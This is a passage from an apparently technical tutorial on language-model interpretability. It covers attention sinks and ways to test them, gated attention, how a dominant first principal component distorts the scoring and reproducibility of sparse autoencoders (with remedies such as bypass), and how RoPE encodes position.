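The fourth row shows that a position with no content can replace the first token as the sink without making the loss worse. When the researchers replaced the zero value with a fixed vector, the sink rate at the added position fell to 44.4% for a vector of length 5 and 1.5% for one of length 20. At length 20, the first token's sink rate recovered to 25.9%. So heads in these models used the sink because it added little to their output.

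Removing the requirement that attention weights sum to 1 had a similar effect. With sigmoid attention, which only keeps each weight between 0 and 1, the sink rate fell to 0.4%. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum raised the rate to 30.2%. In a model with 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention reduced the rate from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

A head can be idle on some inputs and active on others. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* cites an example from earlier work, a head in Llama 2 7B that attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text but to many different tokens on GitHub code. Anyone who tested this head only on Wikipedia text would classify it as idle.

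Useful circuits can also form before most sinks do. In OLMo 1B, induction heads had formed after about 23 billion training tokens, but half of the model's heads didn't attend mainly to the start token until about 264 billion. Induction therefore doesn't depend on widespread sinks, though a finished model may have come to rely on them.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues (2025) looked for a way that sinks benefit the whole network. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. They concluded that sinks limit this mixing, based on a theoretical analysis and measurements on large released models and models they trained themselves. *the curious case of the bos token* notes that in its Llama-style models the sink formed gradually, over more than 10,000 training steps.

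Attention to the sink can limit how much a change to one later word grows across layers. The sink is the first token, so it can't attend to the changed word and never passes the change on. If the attention weights stay fixed and each layer has a single head whose matrices don't lengthen vectors, each layer can multiply the largest change at any token by at most 1 + m, where m is the largest share of attention that any token gives to tokens other than the sink. Over 32 layers, this crude bound is 2³², or about 4 billion, if m is 1, but only about 4.8 if m is 0.05. Real changes grow by far less than a factor of 4 billion, partly because of normalization.

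If this account is right, there should be fewer sinks where there is less to mix. Gu and colleagues found that models whose tokens could attend only to a short stretch of recent text developed no sinks. This is consistent with the account, but there might also be less need for a head to idle when it has few tokens to choose from. Evidence from model size is also inconclusive, since only Pythia, of the model families they compared, had clearly more sinks in larger models.

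Diffusion language models, which fill in text over many steps and let tokens attend in both directions, seem to depend on sinks much less. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* cites work showing that sinks in these models shift or vanish between steps and that masking the largest ones reduces performance only slightly.

The two accounts are compatible, since heads that are idle at most tokens also mix little information between tokens, but they differ in which experiment is informative. If sinks matter because of their combined effect on mixing, removing the sink from one head may cause no visible damage, and the damage appears only when a researcher removes it from many heads at once.

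### Sinks that mark tokens

On a third view, sinks carry information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts a null position with a staging area, where the model stores information for later use. In 2025, Zhang, Khan and Papyan proposed a staging-area account, "catch, tag, release", in which sinks mark tokens and pass the mark on to later layers.

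The formula for oᵢ allows for this. Tokens that attend strongly to the sink all receive nearly the same vector, aᵢₛvₛ, and tokens that attend to it weakly receive a smaller multiple of vₛ. If aᵢₛ differs between two groups of tokens, the size of this contribution distinguishes the groups, and a later head can use that difference.

A sink's short value vector is weaker evidence against marking than it seems. Suppose the sink's value vector has length 1, the average of the other tokens' value vectors has length 10, and the head gives the sink 0.95 of its attention. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.95 and the other tokens together contribute one of length 0.5, so the sink still supplies most of what the head writes.

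A better objection comes from Llama 2 7B, where Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that the spike tokens contribute nearly the same amount to a head's output at every position, and a contribution that every token receives cannot distinguish one token from another. However, a few heads whose sink contributions vary between positions would be enough to mark tokens, so each head has to be checked separately.

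### How a model recognizes position zero

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is distinctive. A 2026 study that trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its MLPs for each token) traced the sink to a circuit in the first two layers that detects this output. The circuit needs no start token and doesn't depend on the first word's meaning.

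The signal comes from averaging. If a head's value vectors all have length 1 and any two have cosine c, the squared length of its output is

‖o‖² = c + (1 − c) Σ aⱼ²

The first token attends only to itself, with weight 1, so the output there has length 1. For a token that attends evenly to ten tokens, with c = 0.2, the squared length is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, so the length is 0.53. In Llama 3.1 8B without a start token, the output of the first attention layer has an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the 65th.

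MLPs then amplify the difference into the large, nearly constant vector that later heads attend to. The MLPs read a normalized copy of the stream, so they can't respond to the extra length directly. But a longer attention output shifts the direction of the sum of embedding and attention output towards its own, and an MLP can respond to that shift.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* provides causal support for this kind of explanation. It uses two interventions, one of which changes the variance of chosen tokens' representations, and either can create sinks at arbitrary positions.

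Two of Gu and colleagues' training experiments also fit this explanation. Sinks formed at the first token even in a model with no positional encoding, where the causal mask is the only source of information about position. When tokens could attend only to a limited window of earlier text, later tokens formed no sink at the first token of their own window. That token had attended to others before it, so its vector was not distinctive.

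The sink need not be at the first token. In a model trained on texts whose first two tokens had been replaced with random ones, the sink rate was 2.0% at the first token and 14.1% at the second. When a fixed token was in second or third place throughout training, the sink moved to that token.

The two-layer circuit isn't universal either. In Qwen3-4B, the sink becomes prominent only after layer 7. Other work has found that components essential to the sink in one model are missing from other models that also have sinks. A circuit traced in Llama is therefore only a hypothesis about Qwen or GPT-2 until it is tested there.

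### When repeated tokens look like the first token

The circuit makes a mistake on text that consists of one repeated token. Averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector whatever the weights are, so the attention output at every position equals the output at the first:

Σ aᵢⱼv = v

RoPE doesn't prevent this, because it rotates queries and keys but not values. Each layer therefore passes identical vectors to the next. Gu and colleagues prove that all positions then have the same hidden states, including the massive activations, and the attention that would have gone to one sink spreads over many copies of it.

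On random tokens, the first token's sink rate was 75.2% in Mistral 7B and 91.2% in Llama 3 8B, not far below the rates for natural text. On repeated tokens, the rate was 0% in both models. GPT-2 XL, which adds a different learned vector at each position, still had a rate of 62.3% on repeated tokens.

Yona and colleagues (2025) connected this mechanism to language models' known failure when they have to repeat the same token. Their paper also identifies particular neurons that produce the sink. One of the researchers describes the link in the comments on *the curious case of the bos token*. The post's author says there that the failure occurs because the first attention layer identifies texts that contain a single token, and repetition produces false positives.

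Analysts should therefore check for extra sinks wherever a prompt contains a long run of one token, such as spaces or dashes. The identity above is exact only if the run starts at the beginning of the text, because tokens in a later run can also attend to the text before it.

### Testing a single head

The first step is to compare the lengths of aᵢₛvₛW_O and (1 − aᵢₛ)rᵢW_O at each token. These are the two parts of what the head writes to the residual stream. The next step is to plot aᵢₛ over all tokens instead of averaging it. The tokens should come from several kinds of text, including code and any text related to the behaviour under study, because a head may be idle on one kind and active on another.

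The next step is to ablate the whole head twice, replacing its output once with zero and once with its average. If neither changes the behaviour, the head is probably idle on these texts, or other heads make up for its loss. If only the zero ablation does damage, the head supplies a constant that later layers rely on.

Four further interventions separate the possible functions of the sink. In the table, a bar marks an average over all the texts:

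| Intervention | Output of the head | What a change in behaviour suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sink's value | (1 − a) r | The model uses the vector that the sink adds |
| Average the sink's contribution | mean(av) + (1 − a) r | The sink marks some tokens more than others |
| Fix the amount of attention on the sink | āv + (1 − ā) r | The amount varies, and the model uses the variation |
| Mask the sink | r | The head needed somewhere to rest |

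Masking the sink is the most common of these and the least informative. It multiplies the contribution of the other tokens by 1/(1 − a), where a is the attention weight on the sink. Masking will therefore do damage in any head that often puts most of its attention on the sink, whether or not the sink carries information.

The third intervention reveals switches, which the first two can miss. For example, a head's sink might have a value vector of exactly zero, and its share of attention, *a*, might be 0.95 at most tokens and 0.2 at a few. Removing or averaging the sink's contribution changes nothing, because that contribution is always zero. But where *a* drops to 0.2, the other tokens' share rises from 0.05 to 0.8, a factor of 16. Fixing *a* at its average removes the switch and changes any behaviour that depends on it.

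A nonzero constant vₛ can act as a switch in a second way, because the head writes more of it at tokens where a is high. If the second and third interventions both change the behaviour, this variation in how much vₛ is written is at least part of the explanation. If only the third does, the sink works by controlling how much the head writes from the other tokens.

Attribution graphs usually freeze the attention pattern, which hides both effects because *a* never changes. An analyst who finds a switch should then trace the attention scores. By the gate formula, *a* can fall either because the query matches the sink less well or because it matches another token better, and these causes may have different sources earlier in the network.

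A massive activation at the first token doesn't guarantee a sink in a given head. In head 0 of layer 7 in GPT-2 Small, most queries have a negative score with the start token's key. The key is so short that the head's learned key bias dominates it, and this bias points away from those queries.

### Gates and learned sink terms

Some newer models give heads an explicit way to do little. Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, multiplies a head's output by a factor computed from the current token:

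oᵢ = σ(x̂ᵢW_θ) · Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ

W_θ is learned, and a strongly negative x̂ᵢW_θ turns the head off whatever its attention weights are. This form has one gate per head. A learned sink term instead adds a number b to the softmax:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

This has the same effect as adding an extra token with a constant score b and a value of zero. The weights on real tokens sum to σ(log Zᵢ − b), where Zᵢ is the sum of exp(sᵢₘ) over all real tokens, so a head can attend weakly to all of them.

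Removing sinks in this way doesn't seem to bring a lasting benefit by itself. In the 1-billion-parameter models from the first table, gated attention raised the average score on five benchmarks from 52.3 to 54.6 after 20 billion tokens. Reserving channels for the first token also gave 54.6, while making sinks more common. After 100 billion tokens the standard model had caught up, with both it and the gated model at 61.6 and the model with reserved channels at 61.1. The standard model had a larger MLP to match the gate's extra parameters. Heads apparently need a way to output almost nothing, and a sink provides one about as well as a gate does.

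*The curious case of the bos token* describes a GPT-2 model in which a learned vector replaces the start token's residual stream after each block, so the MLPs no longer have to produce it. The start token still received substantial attention, and its values stayed between −3 and 3 instead of reaching about 3,000. Whether this helps training is unclear, because the ordinary GPT-2 runs diverged at around 8 billion tokens, possibly due to a bug.

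Open models now differ in their attention design. Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Qwen3 use ordinary softmax attention. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned sink term to each head, and Qwen3-Next uses gated attention. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee's three Trinity models, the largest of which has 400 billion parameters, also use gated attention. The design can change between versions of the same model family, so it's worth checking the exact model's configuration file before measuring anything.

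Both designs affect how to measure sinks. In a model with a learned sink term b, idle attention goes to b instead of to a real token, so a count over real tokens misses it. This is probably why *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) uses a different sink measure for GPT-OSS. The missing attention, which is one minus the sum of the weights on real tokens, replaces a in the tests above.

In a gated model, the attention pattern can make an idle head look active. A head may put 0.8 of its attention on "France" and still contribute almost nothing because its gate is at 0.01. An attribution method therefore has to include the gate as a factor. Freezing the gate along with the attention weights would hide how the head is switched on and off, as freezing a sink does. The gate is easier to trace than a competition between attention scores because it is a single number with its own weights.

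Some recent designs change more than the gate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes one that has three linear-attention layers, which store the past in a fixed-size state, for every gated full-attention layer. This design also replaces the plain sum in the residual stream with a learned weighting of earlier blocks' outputs, so direct logit attribution would have to include those weights.

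## Training and scoring sparse autoencoders when a few activations dominate

Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that massive activations give attention heads a nearly constant vector to attend to. These activations also dominate the usual score for sparse autoencoders, as the earlier Qwen-2.5-7B example showed. Delisle and Tan measured this effect on the score in ten language models and tested several ways to correct it.

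### Splitting the score in two

Write x for an activation vector, x̂ for the SAE's reconstruction and μ for the average activation. Variance explained is then 1 − U, where

U = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − μ‖², with both sums over tokens

The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which activations vary most around their average. If v is the unit vector in that direction, PC1's share of the variance is

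w = Σ (v · (x − μ))² / Σ ‖x − μ‖²

A few tokens can make w very large. Suppose one token in 100 lies 3,000 units from the others along a single direction, and all other variation adds a squared distance of 2,500 per token. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000² ≈ 89,000, so w is about 97%.

The error along v and the error perpendicular to v are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up:

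U = w · U_PC1 + (1 − w) · U_rest

U_PC1 is the unexplained fraction along PC1, and U_rest is the unexplained fraction in all other directions. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

U_rest ≈ U / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, w is about 0.97, so 1/(1 − w) is about 33. A reported 0.4% unexplained variance therefore becomes about 13% outside PC1. The measured values are 0.44% overall and 14.1% outside PC1.

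The next table covers nine of the ten models. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the output of a middle layer, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text, and scored them on text held out from training.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, as usually reported | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
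| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAE is the best of the nine by the usual score, but the worst when PC1 is excluded. The Gemma-2-9B SAE is the worst by the usual score. Even on tokens with ordinary norms, the Qwen SAE misses 28% of the variance outside PC1, so its errors there aren't confined to the spike tokens.

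The SAEs do capture a good deal of structure. Replacing the Qwen SAE with the 64 principal components after PC1 would leave 59% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. A model can also keep working when U_rest is large. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstructions raised its loss by only 0.12, while the same replacement in Pythia-6.9B, which has a smaller U_rest, raised the loss by 0.24. Papers should therefore report both U_rest and the change in loss.

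An analyst can compute U_rest for an existing SAE without retraining it, but has to measure w at the same layer and on the same tokens as the score. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share is 5% at the embedding, 93% after layer 3 and 45% after layer 10. The length of the texts also matters, because short texts contain proportionally more first tokens. Delisle and Tan scored a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of two lengths:

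| Text length | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, as usually reported | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 88% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 2,049 tokens | 33% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

By the usual score, the SAE looks five times worse on long texts, although its error outside PC1 is slightly smaller there.

### Why each training run rebuilds PC1 differently

A TopK SAE keeps only its k most active features at each token (k = 64 here) and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes only the squared error, so it doesn't penalize large feature activations.

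Suppose the SAE has to rebuild the vector a·v, which lies entirely along PC1. A single feature pointing along v can do it with an activation of a. Two features tilted in opposite directions can do it equally well:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Each feature needs an activation of a / (2 cos θ), and their sideways parts cancel. Since u can be any direction perpendicular to v, and θ any angle below 90 degrees, there are infinitely many perfect solutions. Another run may learn a different sideways direction. If that direction is perpendicular to u, the two runs' features have a cosine similarity of cos² θ, which is 0.25 at 60 degrees.

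This also explains why ablation ranks such features so highly. With a = 3,000 and θ = 60 degrees, each feature writes 1,500 along v and about 2,600 perpendicular to it. Removing one feature leaves the other's perpendicular part uncancelled, so the reconstruction contains a component of about 2,600 in a direction the model may use for something else.

Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each feature's output perpendicular to PC1, which leaves the rebuilt PC1 intact. For the 50 top-ranked features in GPT-2, this caused 97% of the damage that removing the whole features caused. Removing only the part along PC1 caused about 1%. In the other eight models tested, the perpendicular part accounted for between 71% and 107%. (The figure can exceed 100% because the loss is not linear.)

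A feature can therefore rank high just because it cancels another feature in the SAE. But the language model does depend on PC1 itself. When Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 parts of 141 aligned features in Qwen all at once, the loss rose by 6.1, while removing the perpendicular parts raised it by 0.7.

### How often important features recur

To measure reproducibility, Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starts. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with some feature in another run was at least 0.7. They ranked features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. The last two columns of the table show two remedies described below.

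| Model | All features shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 after dropping PC1-aligned features | Top 50 after training without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0% | 13.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
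| Llama-3.1-70B | 56% | 38% | – | 84% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In seven of the ten models, the most important features recur less often across runs than the average feature. About 47 of GPT-2's top 50 features have no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This matters for circuit tracing and for safety audits that start with the most important features.

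The problem comes from a small group of features that Delisle and Tan call tiles. A tile has a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1 but doesn't point mostly along it. Each model has between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recur. Five of the SAEs also have one or two features that point mostly along PC1, and those recur in every run. The problem is limited to the top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's top 150 features, 46% recur, about the same as in the whole dictionary.

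The exceptions are Pythia-70M and the two Gemma models, where PC1 accounts for less of the variance. But the Gemma exception depends on ranking features by ablation. When Delisle and Tan ranked them by activation times gradient instead, 45.5% of the top features recurred in Gemma-2-2B and 16% in Gemma-2-9B, both below the rate for all features. Gemma features selected with a gradient method may therefore not be a stable set.

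The results also depend on the replacement value. Setting a feature to zero at a spike token breaks the cancellation completely. A less disruptive test replaces each nonzero activation with another nonzero value of the same feature. In that test, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any other correction, compared with 52% of Qwen's and 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's.

### Leaving out the first position

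The simplest remedy is to drop the tokens that carry the massive activations. If these are nearly always first tokens, PC1 loses its dominance:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with a start token | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without a start token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
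| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Excluding the first position works for Llama only if the text begins with the special start token, and it barely helps in Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, excluding every special token, wherever it appeared in the array, reduced PC1's share to 14.9%. Excluding tokens by identity is therefore safer than excluding them by index.

Delisle and Tan also replaced each token's PC1 value with the average for its position, and the results help explain the difference between models. The loss stayed at 2.60 in Llama and rose by 0.004 in GPT-2, but it rose from 2.58 to 4.44 in Qwen. Position alone nearly determines the PC1 value in Llama and GPT-2, whereas in Qwen the value also depends on the text.

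An analyst can exclude the first position from the importance ranking without changing an existing SAE. In GPT-2, this raised the recurring share of the top 50 features from 5.5% to 70%.

As we saw earlier, SAEs trained without high-norm tokens harmed GPT-2's performance much more than standard SAEs did when their reconstructions replaced every activation. The same happened in Gemma-2-2B, whose loss was 3.77 with such an SAE and 3.04 with a standard one. An analyst can avoid this by keeping the original activations at the excluded tokens, but the SAE then explains nothing about those activations.

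A good reconstruction score at the first position can be misleading. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that first positions in GPT-2 Small were by far the easiest to reconstruct by the usual normalized error. But in layers where first-token norms are very large, replacing activations with their reconstructions hurt the downstream loss significantly more at those positions. They suggest that the large component matters for predictions at later tokens, which attend to the first one. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

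Gao and colleagues normalized every token's activation, which gives first positions less weight. They trained SAEs for GPT-2 Small in various ways, and the third most frequently active feature always marked the first position. This feature is much more stable than the tiles in SAEs trained on raw activations.

*ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains one SAE on activations from many layers, also normalizes each token and stores its mean and standard deviation to undo the step. This isn't a safe default for every model, though. In Delisle and Tan's Qwen experiments, centring and normalizing each token raised the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 32% to 47%, and the model's loss with reconstructions from 2.50 to 2.66.

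### Penalizing large activations

Tilted features need a larger total activation than a single feature aligned with PC1. In the two-feature example, the activations add up to a / cos θ, which is 2a at 60 degrees, while a single aligned feature needs a. Adding a penalty β Σ zⱼ to the training loss, where zⱼ is the activation of feature j, therefore favours aligned features.

In GPT-2, a penalty of β = 0.3 raised the share of top-50 features that recur from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. In Pythia-1.4B, β = 0.1 raised the share from 10% to 94%.

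The penalty makes the solution repeatable but doesn't remove PC1 from the ranking. In GPT-2, the number of features partly aligned with PC1 grew from about 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The usual score was also as misleading as before, with 0.5% unexplained in total but 13.9% unexplained outside PC1.

The strength of the penalty must be chosen carefully. With β = 10, the Pythia-1.4B SAE left more than half of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that also clipped gradients, β = 0.3 left the SAE almost inactive, with an average of 0.05 active features per token.

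Older SAEs already used a penalty of this kind, with ReLU activations instead of TopK. In eight models, between 95% and 100% of these SAEs' top 50 features recurred. Researchers moved away from this design because, as Gao and colleagues showed, the penalty shrinks all activations towards zero, and TopK reconstructs better with the same number of active features.

Training can also start with one feature already pointing along PC1. In GPT-2, this raised the recurrence rate from 5.5% to 68%, but unexplained variance outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

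### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan recommend a method they call bypass. It removes the PC1 part of each activation, trains the SAE on what is left, and adds the PC1 part back at the end:

p = v · (x − μ)

SAE input = x − μ − p v

final reconstruction = μ + SAE output + p v

The language model still receives the full PC1 value, so its attention sinks keep working, and the SAE no longer has to use features to reconstruct PC1. In standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active features at a high-norm token were at least partly aligned with PC1.

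In the models where important features had been unusually unstable, bypass raised the share of top-50 features that recur to between 73% and 99.5%. It reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. It also reduced the extra loss from using reconstructions by 44% in Qwen and by 0.6–10.6% in the others. Bypass uses one more number than a standard SAE. When Delisle and Tan limited it to 63 features plus PC1 to offset this, it kept 99% of its reconstruction gain in Qwen and 68–80% in three other models.

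Removing PC1 also seems to bring more features into use. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a few features aligned with the dominant directions can be selected by TopK on every input, so that most others never fire. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, more than 70% of features stayed dead for this reason even after subtracting the average activation. The Qwen results fit this description, since the standard SAE used 5,098 of its 14,336 features and the SAE with bypass used 7,638.

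The top-ranked features become more useful in some models but not in others. In one test of subject–verb agreement, Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 features and copied their values from a prompt with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. They then checked whether the model's preferred verb switched between "is" and "are". With standard SAEs, it never switched in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With bypass, it switched on 7%, 37.5% and 2% of prompts, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it switched on about 64% of prompts with either kind of SAE.

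A second version of the test, which edited the SAE reconstructions, also covered indirect object identification. Success on that task rose from 0.4% to 9.9% in GPT-2 and stayed below 4% in every other model, so a reproducible ranking is not enough to find the features behind that behaviour.

The results on interpretability are mixed too. One language model wrote a description of each of the 100 top-ranked features, and another used the description to predict where the feature would fire. Bypass raised the AUROC of these predictions from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's PC1 features fire almost only at the start token, which probably makes them easy to describe. Classifiers that used 20 SAE features to sort texts by topic or sentiment were about equally accurate with and without bypass.

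Bypass preserves PC1 but doesn't explain it. When Delisle and Tan replaced PC1 with its overall average in Qwen, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, so the model depends heavily on it. A circuit built on such an SAE would have to treat PC1 as a separate component and trace it back to the layers that write it. There is little reason to use bypass where PC1 is small. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recurred without bypass.

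Retraining may take too much compute, and many researchers use SAEs that someone else trained. They can keep the SAE and drop from the importance ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes at most 4% of the features and makes the top 50 about as stable as bypass does. It can't improve the reconstruction, because the SAE doesn't change.

### Checking released SAEs

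The public collections mentioned earlier differ in how far the usual score can be trusted. The last column gives the median ratio of U_rest to U for the SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested, where a value near 1 means that the usual score is about right:

| Collection | Treatment of extreme tokens | U_rest ÷ U |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Leaves out start, end and padding tokens | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Leaves out start, end and padding tokens | 2.1 |
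| Llama Scope | Leaves out start, end and padding tokens | 1.02 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | Centres and normalizes every token | 1.03 |
| Qwen Scope | Leaves out activations with very large norms | 98.8 on all tokens; about 1.03 without extreme norms in early and middle layers |

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) also rescales activations, dividing all those at a given layer by one constant so that the same training settings work across layers. This scales PC1 and everything else equally, so w stays the same. Leaving out the special tokens, both when collecting training data and when scoring the SAEs, does lower the ratio, but it still reaches 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B.

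*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) largely keeps this procedure for the newer Gemma 3 models, including the single constant and the exclusion of special tokens from scoring, but it works less well there. A ratio of 2.1 implies that PC1 still holds about half of the remaining variance (1 − 1/2.1 ≈ 52%), so the true unexplained fraction outside PC1 is about twice the reported one. Delisle and Tan tested only the SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter model. The collection covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, so users of the SAEs for larger models would need to measure w themselves.

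OpenAI's SAEs have a ratio of 1.03 on normalized activations, but 10.9 once the original lengths are restored. Their usual score is therefore informative only on normalized activations.

Qwen Scope's SAEs can fail badly when the text includes the extreme tokens. On all tokens at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, one SAE did slightly worse than always predicting the average activation. After Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms, the same SAE left 24% of the variance unexplained.

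*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, and no single norm cutoff is likely to suit them all. In the early and middle layers that Delisle and Tan checked, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm removed the same activations. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed none, and the ratio of U_rest to U stayed at about 4.

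## Separating the effect of position from the effect of content

An analyst can't tell from the single prompt "The capital of France is" whether a head at "is" attends to "France" because the word names a country or because it is the previous token. To separate these explanations, the analyst has to know how the head gets information about word order, and then vary order and content independently.

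### Three sources of positional information

GPT-2's learned position vectors are part of the residual stream from the start, so every layer can read them. A patch that copies a whole residual vector from one position to another copies the position information too.

RoPE acts only on the attention scores, but position can still affect the residual stream indirectly. For example, after a head copies the previous token's content to the current token, the current token's vector depends on word order.

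The causal mask supplies some positional information even without an explicit position encoding. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the start token gets a weight of 1 at the first position and 0.1 at the tenth. A later layer could estimate position from how much of the start token's value vector the head has written. The simplest case is recognizing the first position, which we discussed with attention sinks.

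However, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that, even with the mask, a head with no positional encoding cannot learn to attend to the previous token in every text. When a text repeats a single token, all the keys are identical, so the head must attend to all of them equally.

A less common scheme, ALiBi, subtracts an amount proportional to distance from each attention score. The BLOOM models use it.

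### How RoPE turns distance into a cosine

RoPE splits the channels of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by a fixed angle θ per token. Take one pair, and treat its two channels as coordinates in a plane. The query at token i has length |q| and angle α, and the key at token j has length |k| and angle β. After rotation, the angles are α + θi and β + θj. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair adds

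|q| |k| cos(θr + φ),  with r = i − j and φ = α − β

to the score, before the usual division by √d_h. The absolute positions have dropped out, and only the distance r remains. Content sets the height of the cosine and its starting point φ.

The angle θ differs from pair to pair. In the standard setting it runs from 1 radian per token down to about 0.0001, and Llama 3 uses even slower rotations. The table shows cos(θr) at the two extremes:

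| Distance r | Fast pair (θ = 1) | Slow pair (θ = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 0.54 |

Moving a token by one place changes the fast pair's contribution a great deal and the slow pair's hardly at all.

Training can produce a head that attends to the previous token by setting φ to −θ. The contribution is then |q| |k| cos(θ(r − 1)), which peaks at r = 1. For the previous token to get about 150 times the attention of either neighbour, its score has to exceed theirs by 5. This requires |q| |k| to be about 11 with the fast pair alone, or about a billion with the slow pair alone.

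The fast pair can't pick out a single distance by itself either, because its cosine returns to 0.96 six tokens further away. The head needs several frequencies whose peaks coincide only at the right distance.

### Fast and slow frequencies in trained models

Barbero and colleagues show that RoPE makes attention fade with distance only for particular queries and keys, which limits an older explanation of RoPE based on this fading. With random queries and keys, the average contribution to the attention score is zero at every distance. For any query and distance, there is also a key that puts the peak at exactly that distance.

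"Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?" measured the average length of the query and key in each of the 128 pairs of dimensions that rotary encoding rotates in a Gemma 7B head. These lengths limit how much a pair can add to the attention score. The pairs that rotate slowest had the longest vectors in every layer. Fast pairs mattered mainly in the first and last layers, and two heads in the first layer relied on them heavily. One of these heads attends to the current token and the other to the previous one, apparently whatever the words are.

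From this, Barbero and colleagues conclude that models use fast frequencies to build positional heads and probably use slow ones to carry content. To test the claim about slow frequencies, they trained 2-billion-parameter models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not rotate. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.44, compared with 4.46 for ordinary RoPE and 4.86 with no positional encoding. The improvement over ordinary RoPE is too small to matter, but the result shows that a model can do without those rotations, at least in contexts of 8,000 tokens.

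A single head can use both high and low rotary frequencies. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. It seems to use high-frequency pairs to locate the previous position and a band of low-frequency pairs to locate the start token.

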